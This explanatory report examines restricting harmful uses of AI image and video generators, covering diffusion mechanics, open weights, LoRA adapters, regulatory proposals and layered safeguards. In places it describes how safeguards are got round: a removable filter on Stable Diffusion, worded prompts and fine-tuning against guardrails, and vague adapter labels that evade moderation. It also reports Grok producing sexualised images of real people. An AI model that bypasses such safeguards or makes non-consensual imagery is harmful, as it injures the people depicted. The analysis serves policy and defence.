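# Restricting the Most Harmful Uses of AI Image and Video Generators: Feasibility, Limits and the Cost to Useful AI

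## What does it mean to restrict a use of an image generator?

An AI image generator produces a new picture from a written description, often combined with photographs the user supplies. Video generators produce video in the same way. People use them for posters, product shots, film storyboards, lesson materials and jokes. Some people also use them to make sexual pictures of people they know, illustrations that imitate a living artist, photographs of meals that nobody cooked, and scenes of politicians doing things they never did.

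Use-specific restrictions are a narrower proposal than banning the generators, and would stop only those four uses. They are rules or technical measures that forbid or block one application of a generator and leave the others available. Under them, a restaurant couldn't generate a photograph of a burger it doesn't sell, and an office worker couldn't generate a nude picture of a colleague. Both could still generate other images, such as a decorative menu border or a birthday card.

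Whether rules should target uses at all is a separate dispute. The practical difficulty is that someone must first be able to tell forbidden pictures from permitted ones in time to act. Who can do that depends on how generators work and how pictures reach the public.

### How a generator turns noise into a picture

Most current generators use a method called diffusion, which the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), on a Chinese image model, describes as dominant for high-quality images. Developers train these generators on enormous sets of captioned pictures. LAION-5B, a public dataset whose pictures were used to train the generator Stable Diffusion, lists billions of them. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal study of copyright in these systems, explains the training procedure. The developer gradually adds noise to each picture until only static remains, and a neural network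 then tries to remove the noise. The training program compares each attempt with the original and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. Because the network receives the caption with the picture, it also learns to link words to visual features.

The mathematics is simpler than one might expect. In flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that the Qwen model uses, the corrupted picture is just a mixture:

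noisy picture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

Here t runs from 0 (a clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). The program picks a random t, makes the mixture, and has the network predict the difference "noise − picture". The error is the squared gap between the prediction and the true difference, so it does not depend on what anyone will do with the result. If the prediction is right, subtracting t times the difference from the mixture gives the picture. Recent image and video models increasingly use this variant because it trains faster, according to *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026).

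To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Sander Dieleman of Google DeepMind explains why in a talk written up as AI Engineer's *Building Generative Image & Video Models at Scale* (2026). Many clean pictures could lie behind the same heavy noise, so the network predicts their average, which is a blur. The program therefore moves only a short way towards the blur before the network predicts again. With less noise, fewer pictures remain possible and the prediction sharpens. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as refinement from coarse to fine, with the layout of a scene settling before details such as the texture of a sleeve.

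The user's prompt steers each step. The program makes one prediction without the prompt (u) and one with it (c), then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = u + s × (c − u)

When s is greater than 1, the picture follows the prompt more closely, at the price of variety.

Most systems do all this on a compressed version of the picture. Video requires compression because thirty seconds of high-definition footage comes to several gigabytes of raw pixels. Many video generators then treat the whole clip as a single block, with time as a third dimension beside height and width, and remove noise from all of it together. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* (2025) contrasts this with stop-motion animation, where someone makes the frames one by one. A user can also supply a photograph or a short clip as a reference. The AI Engineer talk gives the example of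 a person who wants to appear in their own generated video, but the same input also accepts a photograph of somebody else.

One set of parameters therefore serves every request. OpenAI says its image models produce more than 3 billion pictures a week (The Next Web, September 2026), and the same network draws both the honest and the dishonest menus among them. It has no separate part for fake menus that a developer could remove. Developers can try to remove a subject or a style from a trained model, a technique called concept erasure, but ramen is the same subject on a false menu as on a true one. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) points out that to make sexual images of real people, a model must be able to both produce sexual content and depict an identifiable person. Each ability has legitimate uses by itself.

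### Hosted models, open weights and adapters

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface, so the provider receives every request and can refuse it. Midjourney and the image tool in ChatGPT work this way. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run or change the model themselves. Well-known examples are Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux for images, and Alibaba's Wan for video.

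A safeguard, meaning any measure that makes a harmful output less likely, can be built into the model or added around it. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a filter around the model that blocked sexual pictures. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that anyone who had downloaded the system could switch the filter off.

People who download a model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to add or strengthen an ability. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of someone who trains a model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. The result is a new model, which its maker can publish for others to fine-tune again. Full fine-tuning is expensive, and much of the activity around image models uses a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

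LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that runs alongside it. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain the arithmetic in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*. Much of a network consists of large tables of numbers. Instead of learning a full table of corrections, LoRA learns two thin tables whose product approximates it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 16,000 if the thin tables are eight numbers wide.

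That saving puts the method within reach of hobbyists. Hawkins and colleagues found that making an adapter that reproduces a particular person's face can take as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Other adapters add an art style or a kind of lighting. *LoRAShield* (2025), a proposal for controlling how others use shared adapters, explains that whole models often exceed five gigabytes, whereas adapters are small enough to trade freely, and that users can load several into one model and set the strength of each. So a person at home can build a harmful generator from parts that look harmless separately, such as a face adapter published for fan art and a model that draws anonymous nudes.

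### Following one picture to the public

Consider a picture of a bowl of ramen that ends up on a delivery app, advertising a dish the restaurant doesn't make.

Image generators are trained on captioned pictures that many people put online, such as photographs of noodles. Whoever compiles the training dataset can leave some out, such as all nudity or everything credited to one painter. But datasets of this size are too large for anyone to know fully, according to *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, and collecting pictures from the web makes it hard to establish where each one came from. Compilers also can't tell from a photograph of noodles whether a generator trained on it will later be used for fraud.

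Next is the model's developer, who chooses the training data, can test what the finished model produces, and decides whether to host it or release the weights. OpenAI writes in the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* that it filters its training data to reduce personal information and harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. Leaving explicit pictures out of the data weakens a model's ability to make sexual images, which it doesn't need in order to make pictures of ramen. Preventing false menus this way would require removing pictures of food.

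If the restaurant owner uses a hosted product, the provider can see much more: the request, any uploaded photographs, the finished picture and the account's history. OpenAI describes one system that reviews the request before generation begins, and another that examines the text and pictures going into the generator and then the result, before the user sees it. The provider can also add a machine-readable mark, either a hidden signal or an attached record, that lets software recognise the picture as AI-made. But a request for "ramen with sliced pork, seen from above" contains no information about the owner's kitchen, and the provider doesn't track the picture after the owner saves it.

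If the owner uses an open-weight model, nobody else can see the requests and refuse them. The developer can't see how the model is used once it has been downloaded. Kamachee and colleagues describe a longer chain for such models. People modify them and publish the modified versions, and other people build those into apps for users with no technical skill. An app's operator may be able to see and refuse requests if generation runs on the operator's machines. The other main intermediary in the chain is the model-sharing site, such as Civitai or Hugging Face, where people publish and download models and adapters.

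A model-sharing site hosts files, not the pictures that visitors later make with them at home, so to decide whether to take a file down, it has to judge what the file is for. According to Qiu and colleagues, moderators rely heavily on what the uploader provides, such as a description, tags, sample images and the trigger words that activate an adapter. An uploader can leave these vague to hide a file's purpose. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) compared the written policies of seven sites and grouped the prohibited or restricted services into ten categories, including sexual content, the likeness of real people, political misinformation, intellectual property infringement, and spam and deception. These policies are already close to the rules the proposal needs, but they would be hard to apply to our owner because he would need only a general-purpose model.

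The owner himself knows all the relevant facts: what he typed, what he means to do with the picture and what his kitchen can cook. Rules that punish the user depend on this knowledge, though they usually take effect after the harm is done.

The publishing platform comes last. Here it is the delivery app, but for other pictures it might be a social network, a newspaper or a stock-image library. Platforms see the picture along with the dish name and price, the account that posted it and complaints from people who ordered. They often can't tell how someone made it, unless a mark survives. Some set rules for what they accept. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, which governs AI-made submissions to its stock library, bars artists' names and phrases such as "in the style of" from titles, keywords and prompts. Adobe can read a title, but it is much less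 able to check a prompt that someone typed into another company's tool.

### Two questions for any restriction

The ramen picture suggests two questions to ask about any proposed restriction. Could someone recognise the harm from the picture alone, or only from how a person uses it? And could whoever recognises the harm also stop it? The answers are quite different for each of the four harms.

Sexual images of real people are the most visible harmful use. Non-consensual intimate imagery means realistic sexual or nude pictures or video of an identifiable person, made or shared without consent. A filter can detect nudity and realism in the output, and often identity, although it can't identify a stranger's face without something to compare it with. Consent can't be detected from the output, but a hosted provider can avoid having to judge it by refusing every realistic sexual picture of a real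 person, which also blocks the few that their subjects agreed to. The provider is especially well placed to stop nudification, the use of AI to turn a picture of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual one, because it has both the clothed photograph and the requested result. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider sees either image. A sharing site might notice an adapter labelled with a person's name, but otherwise the victim may be the first outsider to recognise the harm.

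Fake menu photos are at the other end. They deceive customers when the food doesn't match the picture, but the generator's provider sees only the picture. The same image would be harmless in a cookbook mock-up or on a café wall. To prevent the fraud, the provider would have to refuse all requests for appetising food. That would be an extreme case of over-blocking, in which a safeguard meant for harmful requests refuses legitimate ones. The delivery app is better placed to catch the fraud because it can ask the restaurant for evidence and hear from disappointed customers.

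Political fakes also depend on context, but they contain more signs that a provider can detect. A filter can recognise a well-known politician's face or name, and a scene such as an arrest, but it can't determine whether the picture will be presented as a cartoon, a still from a drama or news. After the picture leaves the generator, someone can add a caption that presents satire as fact, or repost the picture without the caption that marked it as a joke. Platforms can see the caption and the audience, but only after the picture has been made and may already be spreading.

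Recognizing an imitation of an artist's style is sometimes easier than deciding whether to restrict it. A prompt may name the artist, and an adapter's maker may advertise whose drawings it was trained on. But people disagree about whether imitation harms anyone in a way that calls for a restriction. Artists have always borrowed from one another, and a rule against resemblance could also catch human illustrators. The artists who object answer that a generator trained on their pictures without permission can produce unlimited work in their style and compete with them for commissions. Their objection is partly to the training and partly to the competition, and neither is visible in the finished picture, so even a filter that identified every imitation would not settle which ones should be blocked.

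## Should rules aim at uses, at models or at the whole technology?

If a student uses an app to turn a classmate's holiday photograph into a nude, the law could punish the student or the company whose app made the picture. It could also forbid anyone to offer image generators, or put the company under general supervision if it is large enough. Each approach has serious advocates. They would all agree that the student did wrong, but they disagree about who else had a duty to prevent it and how many harmless pictures that duty would block.

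### Punish the act and leave the tool alone

In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that rules should cover only uses. He praises two US measures, the Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews and the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would impose civil penalties for making and distributing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. When he wrote, the Senate had passed the bill but the House had not. It would apply equally whether someone made the image with a diffusion model or drew it pixel by pixel in Microsoft Paint.

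Rules aimed at uses avoid the problem of defining AI. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, point out that if a statute defines AI narrowly, a liar can switch to a program it doesn't cover, and if it defines AI broadly, it may catch ordinary photo editing. They would have legislators define the deception instead. But Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, consider it extraordinarily difficult to define "misleading" in an objective and apolitical way.

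Ng also doubts that a model could enforce such rules itself. He doesn't know how it could tell a real customer who wants help writing a review from a spammer who wants a fake one. Suppose both type "write a friendly four-star review of this blender". Because a filter receives the same words from both, it will refuse the same share of customers as of spammers. If 50 of every 1,000 such requests come from spammers, a filter that stops all 50 also refuses the 950 customers, and one that refuses only a tenth of the customers stops five spammers. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the request doesn't show whether the person has used the blender.

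The argument is about single requests, but a hosted provider also sees each account's history. Few customers have a legitimate reason to request four hundred reviews of different products in one afternoon, so providers can catch some bulk fraud this way, even if they can't catch someone who requests a single fake review.

Among the image harms, the fake menu photo raises exactly the same problem, and political fakes raise part of it. Nudification hardly raises it, because few honest users upload a clothed photograph of a real person and ask for a nude.

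So Ng's best argument doesn't cover the harm that the DEFIANCE Act addresses. For sexual deepfakes, he argues instead that users get past a model's guardrails with carefully worded prompts or by fine-tuning open weights. He is right, but guardrails that determined users can evade may still stop a student who casually tries one app.

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a study of the risks of realistic image generators, identifies other requests that providers can single out, including those for identity cards, corporate notices, clinical scans and crisis scenes. It recommends using targeted blocks to stop forged documents and non-consensual intimate imagery, and checking the rest more closely, so that clearly framed creative and educational work remains practical.

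Other advocates of use rules compare AI to older tools. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, writes that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no separate rules for making hammers. He adds that American law never burdened the basic protocols of the internet, only the people and companies that misused them. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), compares models to web browsers, calculators and word processors. He argues that if the creators of such tools were liable for every misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make them.

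Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups and would gain from lighter duties on developers. That doesn't make him wrong, but it may explain why he describes in detail what compliance would cost a start-up and gives less attention to victims. To help them, he proposes enforcing existing law and training prosecutors better, but he says little about cases in which nobody finds the culprit.

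The hammer comparison also fits hosted generators poorly. A hammer's maker is absent when someone swings it, but the operator of a hosted app receives the classmate's photograph, generates the nude and sends it back. The operator is more like a photo lab that retouches pictures to order. The hammer comparison fits an open-weight model much better, because its developer can't see how people use it once they have downloaded it.

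Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who has co-founded several AI companies, compares AI with people in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026). He argues that everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes only those who commit it. He would still keep testing before release as a baseline, much as societies require drivers and doctors to be qualified. He also writes that conduct illegal for a human must remain illegal when "carried out or enabled by AI". By including "enabled", he goes some way beyond a rule on users alone. A human retoucher who made a nude image from a schoolgirl's photograph for a customer would share the blame with the customer, and it is hard to see why a company that automates the job should not.

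Existing law does not always cover the act either. *AI regulation is coming to your state*, from FREOPP, a think tank sceptical of AI-specific laws, grants that non-consensual deepfakes have "no clean common-law remedy". It accepts a narrow federal statute, the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a report.

### Duties along the supply chain

In October 2023 more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) cites reports that the girls didn't know which boys were responsible or whether the pictures still existed. New Jersey then had no law penalising people who made or shared deepfakes. A new criminal offence would allow such people to be punished, but it would not identify them or establish whether the pictures still existed.

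Miotti and Wasil, of the campaign group Control AI, conclude that the law must reach further back. Billions of people could make a deepfake, they argue, but only a few companies supply the means. They define deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images or videos, made without consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real. Their proposal has duties at each stage:

- People who create or spread deepfakes would face criminal penalties and civil suits.
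- Developers would be liable for negligence unless they had taken reasonable steps to stop their models from making deepfakes, shown that users could not easily get round those steps, and kept illegal material out of the training data.
- Model providers and the cloud companies that rent out computing power would have to monitor customers, detect those trying to make deepfakes and cut them off.

They borrow the monitoring duty from banks, which must check who their customers are and watch for money laundering. For the duty on developers they cite GPS chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons. The chip is an encouraging precedent, but speed is easier to measure than consent or deceit.

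The strongest evidence for the proposal is how rarely anyone catches the users. In January 2024, more than 100 deepfakes of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, circulated on social media, some of them promoting a fake investment scheme. Over $15,000 was spent advertising them on Facebook, and they may have reached 400,000 people. The same group had been behind another deepfake scam months earlier, and Miotti and Wasil knew of no legal action against it. However, Facebook was selling the advertising, so it was also in a position to intervene, not just a model provider.

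The proposal has two weak points. First, it would require developers to make it impossible to commit fraud with their models, and Ng's argument shows why nobody can do that with pictures of food. Second, it depends on keeping models behind interfaces that a provider can monitor and close. Miotti and Wasil, discussing a fake phone call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay at home, write that malicious users would have access to the technology only through such interfaces. That would be true only if developers stopped publishing the weights of capable generators and existing copies disappeared, and Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can withdraw downloaded software. For open-weight models, the plan therefore comes close to a ban on release, which would also affect people who use them for posters and storyboards.

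Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues for a much less disruptive duty. The article responds to the use of Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised pictures of real people. Platform law has long separated users, who make content, from platforms, which carry it. When the platform's own system makes the pictures, however, it can still produce more after posts are deleted and accounts suspended. The article therefore argues that regulators should address both the content and the system's capability to make it.

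"Capability" here can mean either what the trained parameters are able to produce or what a product will produce when a customer asks. Just Security's complaint is mostly about the product, since Grok made unlawful pictures in response to trivial prompts with nothing to stop it. A provider can correct that by refusing the requests, without retraining or withdrawing the model. A rule requiring this would still be a use-specific restriction, and would differ from Ng's only in placing a duty on the company as well as the user. Odanga Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, proposes a rule of this kind, under which image systems would have edits of real people switched off by default.

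Just Security also argues that a tool's legitimate uses should fail as a defence when the harmful use is foreseeable, proportionate controls can reduce it, and the harm is severe. Non-consensual intimate imagery meets all three conditions. Fake menu photos are just as foreseeable, but a generator has no proportionate way to prevent them. People disagree about how severe the harm is when a generator imitates an artist's style. According to Just Security, regulators in several countries moved quickly against Grok because they already agreed that sexual images without consent were wrong, and none of them asked for a moratorium on generative AI.

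### Ban the technology

A few writers would go further. Tom May, in Digital Camera World's *I've got a solution to AI photo fakery*, asks whether governments could ban AI companies from generating images and video. He calls the idea far-fetched, but he can't see what social good the technology does, and he expects that photographers and film-makers would welcome its end. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to outlaw the creation of "counterfeit people", according to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*. He meant AI that passes for a person in any medium, so his ban would not cover a generated landscape.

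*AI Video Should Be Illegal* (Romero, 2025) makes the most developed argument for banning AI video. Romero writes that people know very little at first hand. They believe that a certain man governs Spain, for example, because they trust ballots, broadcasters and newspapers. He argues that convincing fake video damages that trust even when nobody believes a particular fake, because viewers must now check before they believe anything. He sees little benefit to weigh against this harm. He thinks AI video is no better than TikTok as entertainment, and he rejects the suggestion that companies need video generators to cure diseases.

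Use-specific restrictions can't easily prevent a general loss of confidence in footage, because no single use causes it. A legal advertisement with a convincing synthetic actor adds slightly to that loss, and a rule against political fakes would not cover the advertisement.

Romero then raises an objection to his own proposal. He imagines a journalist who obtains genuine footage of a powerful politician committing a crime. The politician replies that the video is a deepfake and that publishing it is therefore illegal. The journalist's source is anonymous and he can't prove the video is real, so he gives up. When people know that fakes are common, a guilty person can more easily dismiss authentic evidence, a problem Curl and Rozenshtein call the "liar's dividend." It exists without a ban, but a ban also exposes anyone who publishes a real video to prosecution if they can't prove it is real.

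A ban would also have to work almost completely to restore trust, because viewers will keep doubting footage as long as they know convincing fakes are possible. Romero admits that enforcement would be hard. A ban on companies would remove the hosted services, which can refuse requests and mark their output, but leave the models people have already downloaded, which nobody supervises. It would probably reduce casual abuse, since most people won't set up a generator at home, but it would also take the tool away from everyone who uses it honestly.

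People's demand for billions of pictures a week only partly answers May's question about what the technology is for, because popularity doesn't measure benefit. FIRE's *Censoring the technologies of free expression*, written when generators such as DALL-E 2 were new, compares them to the printing press. The press did spread falsehoods, as its critics feared, but the censors of the time couldn't have imagined the scientific and cultural advances that followed. The analogy doesn't prove that image generators will be as valuable, but it suggests caution about banning them on the grounds that they have no point, because the most valuable uses of a general tool can take a long time to appear.

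### Supervise the company

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that models and uses are both poor main targets for regulation. They would regulate large developers as companies, as American law does with many banks and insurers. The paper covers frontier AI (the most capable general systems) and dangers such as large cyberattacks or models that deceive their own developers.

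They object to model rules because legislators must identify dangerous models by some measurable property, and the obvious properties go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. OpenAI's small o1-mini model almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The threshold seems even less suited to image abuse, because a hobbyist can train a face adapter at home. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) also find general-purpose models a poor target for regulation, because people can use one model for many purposes and rules on the model may miss where the risk arises.

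Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Texas's HB 1709 as an argument against use rules. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system could materially affect someone's access to services or opportunities such as loans and jobs. They argue that, read literally, it could have required both documents from an employer who posted a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the post. They also point out that some dangers arise during training, before there is any use to regulate. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) gives recent examples in which AI companies' experiments with unreleased models led to cyberattacks on other organisations.

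Neither criticism fully applies to images. HB 1709 and the DEFIANCE Act are both "use-based", but HB 1709 would have required paperwork from everyone who used AI in a whole area of life, whereas the DEFIANCE Act would penalise one act and place no duties on people who don't commit it. Most image harms also can't happen until somebody makes a picture, though there are two exceptions that a rule on users wouldn't address. Artists object to the training itself, whatever anyone later generates, and training data can contain illegal images. Miotti and Wasil recount that researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B and that the organisation responsible for the dataset withdrew it voluntarily.

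Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, supervising any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research towards AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. A specialised image generator might not fit that description, and a nudification app's developer would almost certainly spend less. They don't present the scheme as a way to deal with such apps. They note that many harmful uses are already illegal and accept that others may need new laws.

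### Free speech and the Betamax test

Civil-liberties groups object to rules on the tool and to many rules on its uses. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues that an image generator involves the speech rights of its programmers, the user who writes the prompt, anyone who shares the picture and the audience. FIRE would rely mainly on existing exceptions to free-speech protection, such as defamation. If someone posts a generated image of you breaking into a car, you can sue, just as you could if they had used Photoshop.

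In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, Barthold (2026) argues that most current AI proposals in the United States restrict speech because of its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, so the government must show that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Barthold's leading examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, but the reasoning also poses a problem for use-specific restrictions on images, since these single out images by what they show. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts have blocked California's and Hawaii's laws on election deepfakes for fear that they would deter parody and satire.

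Miotti and Wasil reply that American law already limits some speech and makes exceptions to those limits. A public official who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and the Supreme Court has protected parody. A deepfake law could contain similar exceptions. This reply works well for a narrow law against sexual images or fraud, but not for one that covers every realistic fake of a politician.

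Copyright law has another way to separate a tool from its misuse. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued Sony, the maker of the Betamax video recorder, because customers were copying television broadcasts. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony 5–4. The majority held that a company that sells a copying device is not liable for its customers' infringements if the device is capable of substantial non-infringing uses, and it counted recording a programme to watch later as one.

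A general image generator would easily pass the same test. An app that only undresses photographs seems to have a much weaker case, but "capable of" is a generous standard, and the operator could say that some customers upload pictures of themselves. Miotti and Wasil foresaw the same defence to a British bill that would have punished people who supplied tools intending to enable intimate images. The Supreme Court narrowed the protection for copying tools in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), which made companies liable if they distribute a product with the aim of promoting infringement. Under a similar rule for images, an advertisement that promised to "undress anyone" would count against the operator, whatever else the app could do.

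Betamax is less helpful to the provider of a hosted generator because the provider handles every request, while Sony had no continuing part in what customers did with its recorders. Both cases concern copyright, so neither settles who is responsible for a sexual deepfake, but together they suggest treating general models, purpose-built apps and continuing services differently.

### What American states have chosen

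State legislators have mostly preferred to regulate uses. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* found that roughly three-quarters of the state AI bills it examined targeted downstream uses, such as fraud, impersonation and election manipulation, rather than model design. The centre has a stake in this finding because it proposes that Congress override state laws on model design and training, and the survey suggests that most state legislation would survive such an override.

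The survey also warns that a statute against fraud may look like a rule on conduct but still force developers to redesign their models, if it makes them jointly liable for what users do. Parts of Miotti and Wasil's proposal would work this way.

Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2025 and almost 150 enacted. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked only bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies' development and use of AI, and found 210 in 42 states, of which 20 had passed. It also found a shift from sweeping frameworks to narrower rules. Nearly all states now have laws against sexual deepfakes, and Powers Gardner and Cleland count 31 with laws on election deepfakes. Legislators can clearly pass laws on specific uses, but the number of laws doesn't measure how many deepfakes they have prevented.

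### What each position predicts

If Ng and Perault are right, penalties for people who make and share harmful pictures should reduce the harm without changes to the generators. Prosecutors would have to find enough of these people to deter others. Safeguards inside generators should also turn out to be either easy to evade or a hindrance to honest users. The main drawbacks of relying on penalties would be the police and court time required and the harm done before anyone is caught.

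Just Security's argument implies that companies can prevent much casual sexual abuse by refusing a small class of requests, with little loss to other users. Miotti and Wasil expect upstream duties to achieve more, including reducing fraud and election interference. But those duties would have greater drawbacks, because providers would have to monitor their customers and developers might have to stop publishing weights.

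Romero thinks none of this will restore trust in video. The ban he proposes would rule out every legitimate use, and it would bring the benefit he most wants only if it were nearly complete. Because Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme covers only a handful of firms, a government should be able to manage it, but it would have little effect on small apps and home-made adapters.

Curl and Rozenshtein expect a rule to work better the more precisely it identifies a harm and the party best placed to prevent it. This favours different targets for different pictures. The best-placed party is the delivery app for the false bowl of ramen and the company that runs the nudifying app for the classmate's photograph, unless the student uses an open-weight model at home. Howell (2026) makes a compatible argument about AI in general in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, writing that developers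 of frontier models can't manage the risks alone and that the industries using AI must share the work.

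## Can a hosted generator refuse one use and still serve the rest?

For more than twenty years, many colour copiers have blocked the copying of banknotes, and image editors such as Adobe Photoshop have blocked the printing of scanned ones, although both handle almost any other picture. Use-specific restrictions on a hosted generator would have to be about as selective to work.

### The banknote precedent

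Copiers look for a pattern of five small circles, repeated across a note at different angles. On some American bills, the circles are the zeros in small yellow numbers. Image-editing programs rely on a digital watermark, a signal in the note's artwork that software can read but people don't notice. According to Currency News, Digimarc supplies the watermark, which is the central part of the Counterfeit Deterrence System. The system dates from 2004 and comes from the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), a group of 36 central banks and note-printing authorities.

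Banknotes are unusually easy to protect from copying. Central banks design the notes, so they can mark them before anyone has a chance to copy them. The software only has to detect that mark, which ordinary photographs don't contain, and doesn't have to judge whether a picture is harmful. Hardly anyone has a lawful need for a faithful copy of a banknote, although some graphic designers worried that the system would interfere with lawful pictures of money. According to CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, leading manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily, and it doesn't track what people do with their machines.

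A photograph of a colleague has no mark that means "do not undress", and a false picture of ramen isn't a copy of anything, so software has no original to compare it with. Cartoon characters and famous faces are probably the closest equivalent to banknotes, since a provider can at least put them on a list. For everything else, the provider has to judge what a picture means instead of searching for a known signal, and it will sometimes refuse harmless requests and allow harmful ones.

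### What each safeguard can see

Suppose a history teacher asks a hosted generator for a picture of a surgeon treating a wounded soldier in a 1916 field hospital, and an office worker uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude image of them. With good safeguards, the generator would fulfil the teacher's request and refuse the office worker's.

**Account rules** apply before either of them types anything. *Moderating Synthetic Content* (Fisher, Howard and Kira, 2024), an article on how platforms should treat AI-made material, quotes OpenAI's rules of the time, which required users not to "repurpose or distribute output from our services to harm others". This wording covers harms that no filter could detect, including the false menu. A rule doesn't detect abuse, but it gives the provider grounds to close an account once something else has revealed the abuse.

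**The request check** comes next. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card, the company uses classifiers for this, which are models trained to sort material into categories. They can detect that the office worker has combined a real person's photograph with a request for nudity, but not whether the colleague agreed. They also check only the request, so they will miss a picture that turns out worse than the words suggested.

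**Refusal training** works on the language model that sits between the user and the generator in a chat product. Developers train this model on examples of requests to decline and requests to fulfil. The model receives the whole conversation, so the teacher's earlier messages about her lesson can make it more likely to fulfil her request. But it cannot verify those messages, and anyone can claim to be a teacher. Developers can also alter the generator itself by concept erasure or by filtering its training data. These methods matter most for open-weight models.

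**Steering during generation** changes the picture while the program is making it. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe one version. The generator first turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a text embedding. Partway through the removal of noise, the program estimates what the finished picture will look like and gives the estimate a safety score, for instance with a nudity detector. It then works out which small change to the embedding would raise the score:

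new embedding = old embedding + ρ × (direction in which the safety score rises fastest)

The number ρ sets the size of the change, and generation continues from the new embedding. Steering uses a preview of the picture, which the request check does not have, but the early previews are blurry and the detector has no information about the picture's purpose. Over-blocking is also harder to notice, because the user gets a picture rather than a refusal and may not realise that the program has changed what they asked for.

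**The check of the finished picture** is the last one before the user sees anything. OpenAI uses a model trained to reason about its content policies. Video needs more checks, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists prompts, frames of the finished video, audio transcripts and users' comments among the things checked. At this stage the safeguard can detect nudity, wounds and often a recognisable face in the image itself. It still can't account for a caption added later. Fisher and colleagues also point out that guardrails usually allow openly fictional scenes, since many people use these tools to make fiction.

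**Abuse monitoring** continues after delivery. Besides watching accounts for bulk abuse, the provider can act on complaints. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* describes the video service's tools for reporting videos, profiles, messages and comments, and its takedown process for creators who think a video infringes their work. A complaint can establish that the person in the picture didn't consent, information that every earlier layer lacked. But it arrives after somebody has seen the picture, and a victim who finds the picture on another website may not know which company's generator made it.

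Determined users can evade any of these layers some of the time, which is one reason companies use several.

### How much legitimate content survives

A safeguard that refused every request would stop every harmful picture, so a fair test must also count the legitimate content a safeguard disturbs. In *Keep It CALM* (October 2026), Park, Lee and Shim judge safeguards on "coverage", which is how much harmful content a safeguard reaches, and "selectivity", which is how little it disturbs nearby legitimate content.

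Many steering methods assume that unsafe requests have something in common, which a program can find once and then subtract from every prompt. Park and colleagues tested this assumption on text embeddings. For each of seven categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, they collected 30 unsafe phrases and matching harmless ones. The unsafe categories had about as little in common as unrelated harmless subjects, and far less than breeds of dog do. A remover built from six of the categories covered the seventh poorly. Covering all seven meant removing a great many directions of meaning at once, some of which also encode harmless subjects.

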